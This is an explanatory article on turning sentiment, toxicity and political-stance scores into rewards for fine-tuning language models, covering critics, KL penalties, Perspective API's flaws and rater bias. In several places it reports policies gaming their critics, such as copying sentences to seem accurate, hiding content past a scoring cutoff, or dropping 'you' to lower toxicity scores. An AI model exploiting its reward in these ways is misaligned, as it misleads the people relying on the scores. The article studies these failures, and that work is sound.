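# Sentiment, toxicity and political stance as reward signals for fine-tuning language models

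## How an attribute of text becomes a training reward

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one according to those probabilities, and repeats. Its first training, on a very large amount of text, enables it to write in almost any manner. Fine-tuning is further training that makes some manners more likely than others. One way to fine-tune is to give the model examples to imitate. Another is to have it write, use a second program to score the result for some attribute (how cheerful it is, how insulting, how far it favors one party's position), and adjust the model so that high-scoring text becomes more common. The model being trained is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from scores. The scoring program is called the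 critic.

Developers reward or penalize these attributes mostly for ordinary reasons. The operator of a customer-service bot does not want it to insult anyone, so toxic text earns a low reward. Developers also want to shape tone. Anthropic introduced what it calls character training with its Claude 3 models, and its examples of good character include patient listeners and careful thinkers. Political neutrality has become a goal too. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that come closer to a set of written traits, some of which concern even-handedness. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI argues that ChatGPT only works as a tool for learning if people trust it to be objective, and describes months of work to make that principle measurable. Developers also face outside pressure. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order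 that bars US federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025).

Nothing in the procedure prevents someone from also rewarding text for changing its readers' opinions. By contrast, one trait Anthropic intends for Claude is to avoid rhetoric that could unduly alter people's views.

Training treats tone and stance (the position a text takes for or against something) the same way, as a number attached to a text, but their effects differ once many people read the output. If a model is slightly too cheerful, each reader has to put up with a little excess cheer but can see it on the page. If it leans slightly toward one side of a tax debate, everyone who asks gets the same lean, whereas the differing leanings of a thousand newspaper columnists partly cancel out. The lean is also hard to spot within a single conversation, because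 it may lie in what the answer left out, or in how the model would have handled the opposite request, which that reader never made. Anthropic says it aims for answers that help people reach their own conclusions and do not steer them.

Tone and political stance overlap, though. A warm description of a rent-control bill probably also nudges readers toward supporting it. Hardly anyone wants more insults, but no political stance is neutral to everyone, and engineering can't remove that difference.

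### The loop

For example, the policy might write three continuations of the invented prompt *The train was two hours late, so Marta*. A sentiment critic, here a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is positive, scores each one.

| Continuation | Probability of "positive" | Score (log odds) | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave up and went home in the rain. | 0.10 | −2.2 | −2.3 |
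| read the timetable again. | 0.40 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| found a café and had the best soup of her life. | 0.95 | +2.9 | +2.8 |

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative", so a score of zero means even chances. Unlike the probability, the log odds do not flatten out near certainty. Going from 95% to 99% raises the score from 2.9 to 4.6. The score can always go higher, which is one reason training can overshoot, or continue past the point where a higher score still means a better text.

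Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reduces the update to a product of two factors: the direction in which to change the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the text more likely, and a number for how good the text was. A simple choice for that number is the last column of the table, the score minus the average score for the same prompt. The update then pushes the probability of the soup text up strongly, the rain text down strongly and the timetable text down slightly. This loop repeats with each new prompt, and it has not changed much since Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They ran it on GPT-2, an OpenAI model that is tiny by today's standards, for two million continuations of passages from novels.

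The score applies to the whole continuation, so in the simplest versions every token in the soup sentence gets the same reward, "café" as much as "best". The words that reliably go with high scores emerge only over many prompts. The policy produced the soup sentence by chance, rather than copying an example someone had written, and the update made that sentence more likely. If the policy never wrote anything cheerful, the loop would have nothing to reinforce.

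A simpler kind of update uses the reward only to select which answers the model trains on. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, have a model write several answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and then train the model to imitate the answers they kept. In the example, the soup sentence becomes a training text and the other two are discarded.

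### Kinds of critic

The oldest way to score text for a reward is with a classifier, a model trained on labeled examples to sort texts into categories. Ziegler and colleagues trained one on positive and negative Amazon reviews and used its log odds that a review was positive as the reward. A classifier takes little compute to run, and it measures whatever its labels measured, which in this case was whether a customer liked a product.

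A reward model learns from choices instead of categories. People (or other models) pick the best of two or more continuations of the same text, and training adjusts the reward model until the picked text tends to get the higher score. When the choice is between two texts, the usual method calculates the predicted odds from the difference between their scores. If one text scores 2 points above the other, the predicted chance that a labeler would prefer it is about 88%. Only the difference is meaningful, not either score by itself. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the policy changed. Labelers found it easier to be consistent when choosing the best of four, and 5,000 such choices were enough to train the policy to write happy continuations.

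The third kind, the judge, is a language model with written instructions for scoring. Those instructions are often a rubric, which *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) defines as a set of weighted criteria, each a single checkable statement about the text. The scoring rule in *EvoRubrics* (2026) is typical. The judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and the program adds up the weights of the criteria that the text meets and divides by the highest possible total. Suppose Marta's rubric gives 3 points for a hopeful mood, 2 for an ending that goes well for her, and minus 4 for an insult. The soup sentence scores 5 out of 5, or 1.0. Adding an insult to the waiter lowers the score to 1 out of 5, or 0.2. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a looser method, in which the judge reads the whole list and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10.

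Rubrics can be very long. Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, into 329 items and used 89 of them in their experiments. They wanted each item to cover a single behavior that a judge could score consistently from the material it was given. Some behaviors can't be scored from the answer alone. For example, agreement with a user may be flattery or may be honest, so for such items the judge also sees new answers to the same question asked without the user's opinion.

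A rubric is attractive because anyone can read it and change a weight, but the reward also depends on the judge that applies it. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on medical and science questions under five different judges, and the results varied substantially with the choice of judge alone. Simply averaging the judges' scores did not beat the best single judge.

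The word "critic" has an older meaning that causes confusion. In much of the reinforcement learning literature, it refers to the value function, a part of the training algorithm that predicts future reward from unfinished text. Given *found a café and had the*, a value function would predict a good score before the text mentions soup. It learns to predict scores assigned by something else, and its predictions are used to make the training updates less noisy. Some popular algorithms omit the value function and compare several continuations of the same prompt, as the table does.

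### How far the policy has moved

To measure how much the loop has changed the model, trainers compare it with a frozen copy from before fine-tuning, called the reference model. The usual measure is KL divergence. For each text the policy writes, trainers divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model and take the logarithm. The average over many texts is the KL divergence, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every text.

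One way to picture a nat is to imagine a policy that writes exactly like the reference model but discards every continuation outside some favored group. If that group made up half of what the reference model wrote, the divergence would be 0.7 nats. At 10 nats, where Ziegler and colleagues held their sentiment training, the group would be about one continuation in 22,000. Spread over the 24 tokens of each continuation, that makes each chosen token only about one and a half times as likely as under the reference model.

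KL divergence is asymmetric. It heavily penalizes text that the reference model would almost never have written, but adds little penalty when the trained model stops writing things that the reference model often wrote. It also measures changes in probability without regard to what the text means. A large change in stance can therefore produce only a small divergence. If a model took each side of a question half the time before training and always takes the same side afterward, the divergence is only 0.7 nats, provided nothing else about its writing changed.

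The KL term is mainly used to limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. Trainers commonly subtract a multiple of it from the critic's score. For Ziegler and colleagues it was also part of the task, because their labelers judged only how happy a continuation was and the KL term had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Lambert describes this penalty as standard in most training on human preferences as of 2026, although many who train models to reason through problems with checkable answers now omit it.

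### The quality wanted, the definition and the score

"Train it to be cheerful" covers three different things: the quality somebody has in mind, the definition given to labelers or a judge, and the number the critic produces. Social scientists have long kept such things separate when measuring ideology or media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate AI should do the same: start with the broad idea, narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument that follows the definition, and only then take measurements.

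Labelers in the 2019 sentiment task had instructions to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation, considering the moods of the characters and narrator as well as the mood that the events implied. They also had to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. The definition of sentiment therefore included both happiness and inoffensiveness, which the reward model combined into one number. One night, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent while training favored the lowest-rated content. By morning the model wrote sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, whereas a reward that measured only happiness should have led it to write gloomy text.

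Labelers who share a definition still disagree. When two labelers chose among four continuations, they picked the same one 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Two of the researchers, who presumably understood the definition better, agreed 62% of the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since many of the continuations were about equally happy. But it makes a reward model's score a kind of average over people who often disagree.

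The choice of critic matters at least as much. In a comparison by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices to the one trained on the Amazon classifier in 77% of cases. This is probably because what makes a product review positive differs from what makes a scene in a novel happy. But the labelers who judged the result came from the same pool as those who supplied the training choices, and the researchers themselves call this sort of evaluation perilous. It can show that the policy fits the labelers' judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what people wanted.

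In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, and told labelers to penalize inaccuracy. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and labelers can check for it quickly. On news articles, the resulting model copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a summary written by a person in 89% of cases. The researchers disagreed, and found the human summaries better at conveying the overall message. A more accurate reward model would not have helped, because it would have learned more faithfully the labelers' habit of treating copying as a sign of accuracy.

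This is why Wallach and colleagues want people to debate what a concept means before they debate how to measure it, and want the first debate to include people who don't build models. Their running example, text that demeans social groups, is close to toxicity. Somebody has to decide which groups count and which patterns of language count, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. Then somebody has to decide who should label the text. Linguists know the patterns, members of the groups know things that linguists may miss, and crowdworkers are cheaper than either but may need more training.

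## Scoring sentiment and toxicity

People use "sentiment" to mean several different things, and a critic that measures one of them can be badly wrong about the others. For example, a book reviewer might write, *I wept through every chapter of this superb biography of Mayor Ortiz, and I still can't decide what I think of her.* A critic for emotional tone should give this line a low score because it is sad, a critic for verdicts should give it a high score because it praises the book, and a critic for attitudes to Ortiz should give it a middling score because the reviewer is undecided about her.

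Star ratings are easy to collect as labels because customers supply them with their reviews. A classifier trained on them, like the Amazon one in the 2019 experiment, learns to predict whether a reviewer liked the product. That works for sorting reviews, but it can cause problems when a developer uses the classifier as the critic to make a customer-service bot sound cheerful. The bot can then earn reward by praising the company's products, even though the developer only wanted a cheerful tone.

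Attitudes toward a target take more work to score. *Ortiz was brave to take on a crook like Lindqvist* is warm toward one person and hostile to the other. A single score for the whole sentence might be near neutral, which would be wrong for both, so the critic needs the target's name as well as the text. Even then, a person's attitude toward a politician can differ from their stance on a policy, since someone can adore the mayor and oppose her rent-control bill.

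### Log odds as a reward

A classifier usually computes an unbounded number and then converts it to a probability. Using the log odds as the reward recovers that number, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 give rewards of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Each time the gap between the probability and 1 shrinks by a factor of ten, the reward rises by about 2.3.

Under this reward, turning a gloomy text (0.1) into a cheerful one (0.9) earns 4.4 points, while pushing the cheerful text from 0.9 to 0.999 earns 4.7. Most readers would care a great deal about the first change but might not notice the second.

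Trainers accept this because log odds also separate scores at the bottom of the scale. Early in training, nearly everything the policy writes may be gloomy. A text scored at 0.01 is a little less bleak than one at 0.001, but the two probabilities are almost equal, so a reward based on probability would give the policy hardly anything to learn from. Their log odds differ by 2.3. A trainer who wants the steep slope at the bottom without the one at the top can cap the reward, for instance at 2.2, so that raising the probability above 90% adds no reward.

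The extra points at the top also probably don't measure happiness. The simplest classifiers calculate the log odds by adding up a weight for each word, so if "wonderful" has a weight of 1.5, a second "wonderful" adds another 1.5. Neural classifiers are less crude, but they are usually trained with only positive and negative labels, which don't show whether a text at 6.9 is happier than one at 4.6. The probabilities are also hard to check. A well-calibrated classifier is wrong on one in a thousand of the texts it scores at 0.999, so a tester needs many thousands of these texts to count even a handful of errors.

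### When the score depends on a name

A fair sentiment critic should give the same score to *Ebony feels miserable* and *Amanda feels miserable*. Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad tested this in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018). They wrote 8,640 English sentences from templates, changing only the person's name or gender, and ran them through 219 systems that had entered a competition. Several systems consistently gave slightly higher emotion intensity scores to sentences about one race or one gender.

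Po-Sen Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to model-written text in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2020). They swapped the country, occupation or gender in a prompt and compared the sentiment of the continuations. Models trained on news and on Wikipedia both showed considerable differences. These systems are old, so the size of their biases is little evidence of how biased a 2026 judge is. But the test is easy to reuse on a newer judge by changing the name in a text, scoring it again and comparing the two scores.

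Log odds can magnify a small difference in probability. A gap of two percentage points between names becomes 0.08 if the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.52, but 1.1 if they are 0.97 and 0.99. If the name was in the prompt, every continuation gets roughly the same bonus or penalty, and subtracting the average reward for that prompt removes it. But when the policy invents the characters, continuations with higher-scoring names outscore the others slightly more often, and over many updates the policy may come to use those names more.

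### What a toxicity score estimates

For most of the past decade, the standard tool for scoring toxicity was Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to filter training text in 29. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the discussion. The service scores toxicity from 0 to 1 and can also score attributes such as insult, threat and profanity.

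The toxicity score is meant to estimate how likely readers are to call a comment toxic. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between three and ten crowdworkers labeled each training comment, and the share who called it toxic became its label. In documentation that a user quotes on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic.

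The share of readers who find a comment toxic is different from how bad the comment is. Nearly everyone may agree that a petty insult is toxic, while many readers miss a veiled threat. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings and examined the worst mismatches. Among the high-scoring comments that people did not find toxic, 82% contained profanity, as in "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". The low-scoring comments that people did find toxic included advice to lock some people in an unventilated room and pipe in car exhaust. A policy trained to lower Perspective's score could therefore gain more by removing harmless profanity than by removing a calmly worded suggestion of murder.

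It is uncertain whether a score of 0.8 means that eight people in ten would find a comment toxic. Google's technical specification describes the same number as a level of confidence in the label. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a set in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real forum. Suppose that 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in that set are toxic, which gives odds of 4 to 1. On a forum where only one comment in twenty is toxic, the odds fall by a factor of 19, and a comment with the same score has about a 17% chance of being toxic.

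This matters a lot to anyone who counts toxic comments above a threshold. It matters less for a reward based on log odds, because the correction subtracts the same amount (here 2.9) from every text, and the loop compares texts with each other. Other flaws would damage a reward more. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, perhaps 80 or 90 words, and that its documentation did not mention this limit. A policy that wrote long answers could put anything after that point without changing its score.

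They also found that the raters' definition of toxicity differed from the public one. The public definition covers comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but raters could apply the label if either part held. Toxic content also doesn't reliably drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

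### Who finds a comment toxic

Raters in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* disagreed in some way about 85% of comments. Even when they all agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. Overall, they labeled 53% of the material "not toxic", 39% slightly or moderately toxic, and 8% very or extremely toxic.

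Raters disagree partly through carelessness or chance, but also because of what they believe. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did people with more conservative politics (−0.44).

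A second study by the same team was more like ordinary labeling work. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The link with racist beliefs was in the same direction but weaker. More conservative raters also tended to rate posts in African American English as more toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the racist beliefs scale. This could happen without anyone at Jigsaw intending it, if enough of the original raters shared those views, or if the classifier reacts to swear words and so misses anti-Black posts that are politely worded.

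Dialect has a more direct effect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Among tweets the crowdworkers had not found offensive, the classifier wrongly labeled 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. A classifier trained on a second, larger dataset wrongly labeled 26% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets. Perspective showed the same problem. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, a score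 of 95%.

These error rates treat the crowd's labels as correct, but the raters contributed to the problem. Sap and colleagues showed 1,351 tweets to new raters, five per tweet. Some raters saw only the text. Others also saw which dialect the tweet was probably in, or instructions to consider the author's likely race. Raters who saw only the text answered 42.5% of the time that a tweet in African American English could offend somebody. This fell to 33.1% when the dialect was shown and to 30.1% when race was mentioned. Three quarters of the raters were white, and some raters may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, a line of extra information changed about one answer in ten, so a label does not depend on the text alone.

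The classifiers in these studies were simple by today's standards, and few people would choose them now, but the biases have lasted longer. Hartmann and colleagues still list over-flagging of African American English and under-detection of hate against marginalized groups among Perspective's faults. Scores also vary by language. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, compared with 0.97 for the same insult in English. In early tests, Jigsaw itself found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

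If a toxicity score is biased against a dialect or group, using it as a reward trains the model to avoid that dialect or mentions of that group, as well as insults. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) tried to prevent this in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*. They trained their toxicity critic to make fewer errors on text that mentions identities, then used it to fine-tune GPT-2.

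### Retraining and closure

A trainer who relies on an outside service also depends on that service staying the same, and Perspective has changed. RealToxicityPrompts is a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to provoke toxic continuations. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective by September 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues scored the same openings again in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), and the number rated toxic dropped from 21,744 to 11,676.

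Many of the new scores were better. The opening "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" scored 0.87 in 2020 and 0.01 in 2023. "Are you developing an IoT product" went from 0.78 to 0.02. Some strings of slurs and swearing that the old version had missed now scored high. The retraining probably improved the service, but it meant that old and new scores were no longer comparable. When the team rescored the outputs of 37 language models on a public leaderboard, the share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, and one model moved from 35th place to 23rd. One method for reducing toxicity seemed far more effective than when it was published a few months earlier, because the average worst-case toxicity of the same generated text fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

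Jigsaw sometimes announced updates, but gave users no way to keep an old version. If the service was updated while someone was using it as a critic, the training target would have changed partway through.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, and that the company will not help users move to another service. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access in February. It says that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rerun old experiments. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed point of comparison, but they advise against using these scores as the standard for new work.

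No single tool has replaced Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it shares much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and according to its documentation it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author meant. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that anyone can download and run, and they take a written policy describing what to flag. On a support thread at Discourse, which makes forum software, people who had relied on Perspective were advised to use a general language model instead.

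Toxicity scores depend on which classifier produces them. On a set of tweets, *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify, but only 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's service. At 0.72, about half of the variation in one score is unrelated to the other. This disagreement may be useful, because for years Perspective filtered training text, labeled datasets and scored the finished models, so a model that had learned Perspective's errors would score well for repeating them.

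### Language models as toxicity judges

Classifiers have trouble when a text's meaning depends on context. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective treated counterspeech, which may quote an insult to condemn it, as hateful. It also over-flagged slurs reclaimed by the groups they once targeted and missed hate that relied on background knowledge. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) found that Perspective's scores for openly misogynistic tweets peaked above 0.7, the threshold Google recommended, but tweets that only implied misogyny did not resemble what the model had been trained to classify as toxic.

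A language model should do better here, because its training text is broad enough for it to recognize allusions and a developer can instruct it to distinguish quoting a slur from using one. It can also work without labeled examples. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) shows a chat model a conversation and asks whether it is safe to write the next turn. It compares the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no", and counts the conversation as toxic if "no" gets at least half. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is again a log odds, so a trainer could use it directly as a reward. These classifiers outperformed the services from OpenAI and Perspective by up to 28.4%. The method works because developers have trained chat models to refuse harmful requests, so it presumably works best on the kinds of text they had in mind, which may not include ordinary rudeness.

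*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared judges with people on a much larger scale, using 1.25 million comments from news sites. Most comments had four crowd ratings, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same question as the raters, with the same definitions. The crowd rated 7.6% of comments toxic. Haiku flagged 22%, and Sonnet flagged 27% of a smaller sample. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, flagged 57%.

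Much of Haiku's excess came from comments containing the word "you" (or a form of it, such as "your"). Among comments that the crowd did not find toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no such word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, checked against the others, flagged 6% and 10%.

Haiku seems to flag comments for the word "you" itself rather than for hostility that the crowd overlooked. Yue and Vance tested this by changing only the pronouns. Haiku flagged "You're lecturing a fence post" but not "They're lecturing a fence post". Replacing "you" with "they" in harmless replies at least two levels down in a thread lowered the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%, and the reverse change in harmless comments that had said "they" raised it. Even among comments in which no rater had found toxicity, an insult or a threat, Haiku flagged 8% of those without a "you" and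 43% of those with four or more.

Showing Haiku the preceding comment did not fix the problem either. Replies deeper in a thread say "you" more often because they address someone, so Haiku's toxicity scores rose with depth, while the crowd's fell slightly. The gap between the two trends was 1.29 percentage points per level when Haiku saw each reply alone, and grew to 1.59 when it also saw the preceding comment. By contrast, one group of human raters who saw the preceding comment called 1.2% of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, who had not seen it.

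Older classifiers were mostly less sensitive than language models to words like "you". When every critic flagged the same share of comments as the crowd, the seven language models flagged harmless comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. The ratio was 3.2 for Detoxify and at most 2.4 for the other classifiers. The newer critics therefore have their own bias, and a definition in the instructions does not remove it. They are still more likely to judge quotation and implied insult correctly than a tool that reacts to swear words, but a developer should test each of these cases separately. The form of the question also matters. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 using Perspective's definition, and the researchers counted only as many of the highest-rated comments as the crowd had found toxic, its error about threads fell to a third of its earlier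 size.

The usual quality check, agreement with human labels, would not catch this error. Agreement is often reported as kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Haiku's 0-to-100 ratings had a kappa of 0.31 with the crowd, and the open model Gemma's answers had 0.26, yet Haiku was further off about how toxicity changes within a thread. Such errors matter more when the scores are used as a reward than when they are averaged. If dropping "you" raises the score, training will make the policy drop it, and a model that writes forum replies would learn to talk about people rather than address them. Chat assistants may escape this problem, since Haiku did not over-flag "you" in conversations between people and chatbots.

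### One score for readers who disagree

Suppose five women and five men rate two comments. Five people object to the first, with no pattern to who they are. All the women and none of the men object to the second. Both comments score 0.5, because the score measures the share of raters who object but not who they are. A policy trained on this score would be penalized equally for either comment.

The oldest way to handle disagreement among raters is to take the majority vote. This gives a clear label, and it makes sense if the raters resemble the text's readers and a product needs one rule for all of them. But it discards how much the raters disagreed, since six votes out of ten count the same as ten out of ten. It also favors whichever group supplied the most raters. In the larger of the two studies of raters' beliefs, 85% of participants were white, which is not unusual for American crowdwork.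 When such a pool rates a post about Black people, the majority label can go against the judgment of every Black rater.

Another reply is to choose a panel deliberately and state who is on it. For their 571 posts, Sap and colleagues collected two ratings from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black raters. Outsiders can check what a score of four out of six from this panel means, and dispute it. Black raters have a third of the votes, well above their share of the US population. That may be right for posts about race, but it needs to be justified. Small panels are also noisy. If the wider public were split evenly and the six raters were drawn from it at random, at least five would still agree 22% of the time. According to a summary by Perspective API, Jigsaw's researchers went further by comparing classifiers trained on separate pools of raters, and found that raters'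 identity made a significant difference on comments about identity.

A language model can also predict each group's reaction, which costs far less than hiring raters from the group. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), the model receives a few comments with the percentage of women who rated each one toxic, then estimates that percentage for a new comment. Repeating this for other groups gives a separate estimate for each. The model may substitute a stereotype of the group for its members' opinions, so its estimates need checking against real ratings from each group.

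Training requires a single reward, so someone has to combine the predictions for different groups into one number. Suppose the predicted shares of people who object to one text are 10%, 10% and 70% in three groups, and the shares for another text are 30% in every group. The averages are equal, so a reward based on the average is the same for both texts. A reward based on the group with the largest share of objectors is higher for the second text. That rule protects small groups, but it also lets any one group veto a text, including a group that objects to the mere mention of another.

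Choosing the groups is at least as hard. In the study with 641 raters, Black participants found the anti-Black posts somewhat more offensive than white participants did, 3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale. Raters' racist beliefs made a much bigger difference. Separate models of Black and white readers would therefore miss most of the disagreement about those posts. Grouping people by belief would capture more of it, but a developer would then have to decide how much say people with racist beliefs should have over what counts as toxic.

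## Scoring political stance

Stance, unlike toxicity, has to be toward something. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, call this the target, which can be a person, policy, movement or product. One of their example tweets reads "The pregnant are more than walking incubators. They have rights too!" Its author probably supports legal abortion, so the tweet should be labeled "for" if the target is "legalization of abortion" and "against" if the target is "pro-life movement".

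An ideology, such as liberalism or conservatism, is a pattern of stances across many issues. Slant is a tilt toward one political side in a text's claims, emphasis, omissions or refusals. A text can have a slant without taking a stance, and researchers disagree about where to look for slant. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) compares rival definitions of political bias in news. Under one, an article is biased if its wording praises or blames a party. Under another, coverage is biased if it keeps returning to one side's scandals and plays down comparable ones on the other. A third counts framing as biased if it pushes readers toward one interpretation when the facts allow several. An article about a rent-control vote that quotes only landlords would have biased coverage even if it avoided loaded words.

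### Sentiment is not stance

A cheerful sentence can express opposition to its target. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" An angry sentence can also express support, as in "It's a disgrace that families are still waiting for this rent-control bill."

Mohammad and colleagues tested how well sentiment alone predicts stance. People labeled more than 4,000 tweets, covering five targets, for both stance and sentiment. The researchers then predicted stance from the human sentiment labels, as if they had a flawless sentiment critic. For each target they used whichever rule worked better, "positive means for" or "positive means against". The predictions scored 53 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100, compared with 40 for always guessing the most common stance. On abortion, knowing a tweet's sentiment barely helped, with scores of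 41 and 40.

Tone is least useful for predicting stance when both sides are upset. During Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation in 2018, his supporters were furious about the delays and his opponents about the sexual assault allegation. In a hand-labeled sample of tweets from those weeks, the correlation between sentiment and stance was 0.03. Classifiers trained on sentiment were very accurate at classifying the tone of these tweets, but little better than chance at identifying who supported him.

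Scoring sentiment toward the target, instead of the general mood, helps only partly. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) includes a tweet that is clearly negative about Hillary Clinton but supports her. Many voters talk this way about a candidate they consider the lesser evil. Other texts take a stance on a target they never discuss. "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" praises Bush, but it also suggests that the writer opposes the target, Donald Trump. About 27% of the tweets that opposed a target gave an opinion about somebody or something else, and Mohammad and colleagues' classifier did much worse on these tweets.

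Language models have since made stance easier to score. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) used small models to label the stance of chatbot answers, and a human check found 58 of 60 labels correct. But the chatbots were answering direct questions, such as who owns Crimea, so their stance was probably much easier to identify than that of a sarcastic tweet.

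### Why a left-right number is hard to define

A developer who wants one number for political lean has to combine stances on many issues, and the result can mislead. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four issues each from a set of 20. The main pattern in the answers was the liberal-conservative divide, but views on labor unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it, and many people gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers. A text that argues for lower taxes and for legal abortion might average out to the middle of a left-right scale, but a reader who disagrees with it on both would hardly call it centrist.

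The left-right scale may not apply outside the United States. Alali and colleagues asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them foreign to American politics. The dispute between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean islands, for example, has no left-wing side. On issues like this, models tended to favor the side whose language the question was in. DeepSeek, developed by a Chinese company, consistently supported the Chinese government where most other models opposed it. A developer who uses one of these models as a stance critic would have to check whether the position it scores as neutral shifts in the same way.

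The political middle also moves over time, and factual claims can become partisan. Climate change became a partisan subject in the United States, so a sentence about rising temperatures can now sound left-wing. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found a related effect in reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained the models to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the few political examples from the data, and used them to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. In 11 of 12 cases, the left-leaning statements received a higher average reward. The models strongly favored left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labor unions, but favored right-leaning ones on taxes.

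It is not clear why this happened. The researchers checked whether true and false statements differed in style in ways that might also separate left from right, but such differences did not explain most of the tilt. The reward models were small, and an older language model, GPT-3.5, wrote the political statements, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how a 2026 critic would behave. The default answers of several current chatbots still please liberals more, according to Stray and colleagues. But the result is a warning for anyone who plans to correct a lean with a reward, because if the critic codes an accurate statement about the climate as left-wing, rewarding a model for being in the middle partly rewards it for being less accurate.

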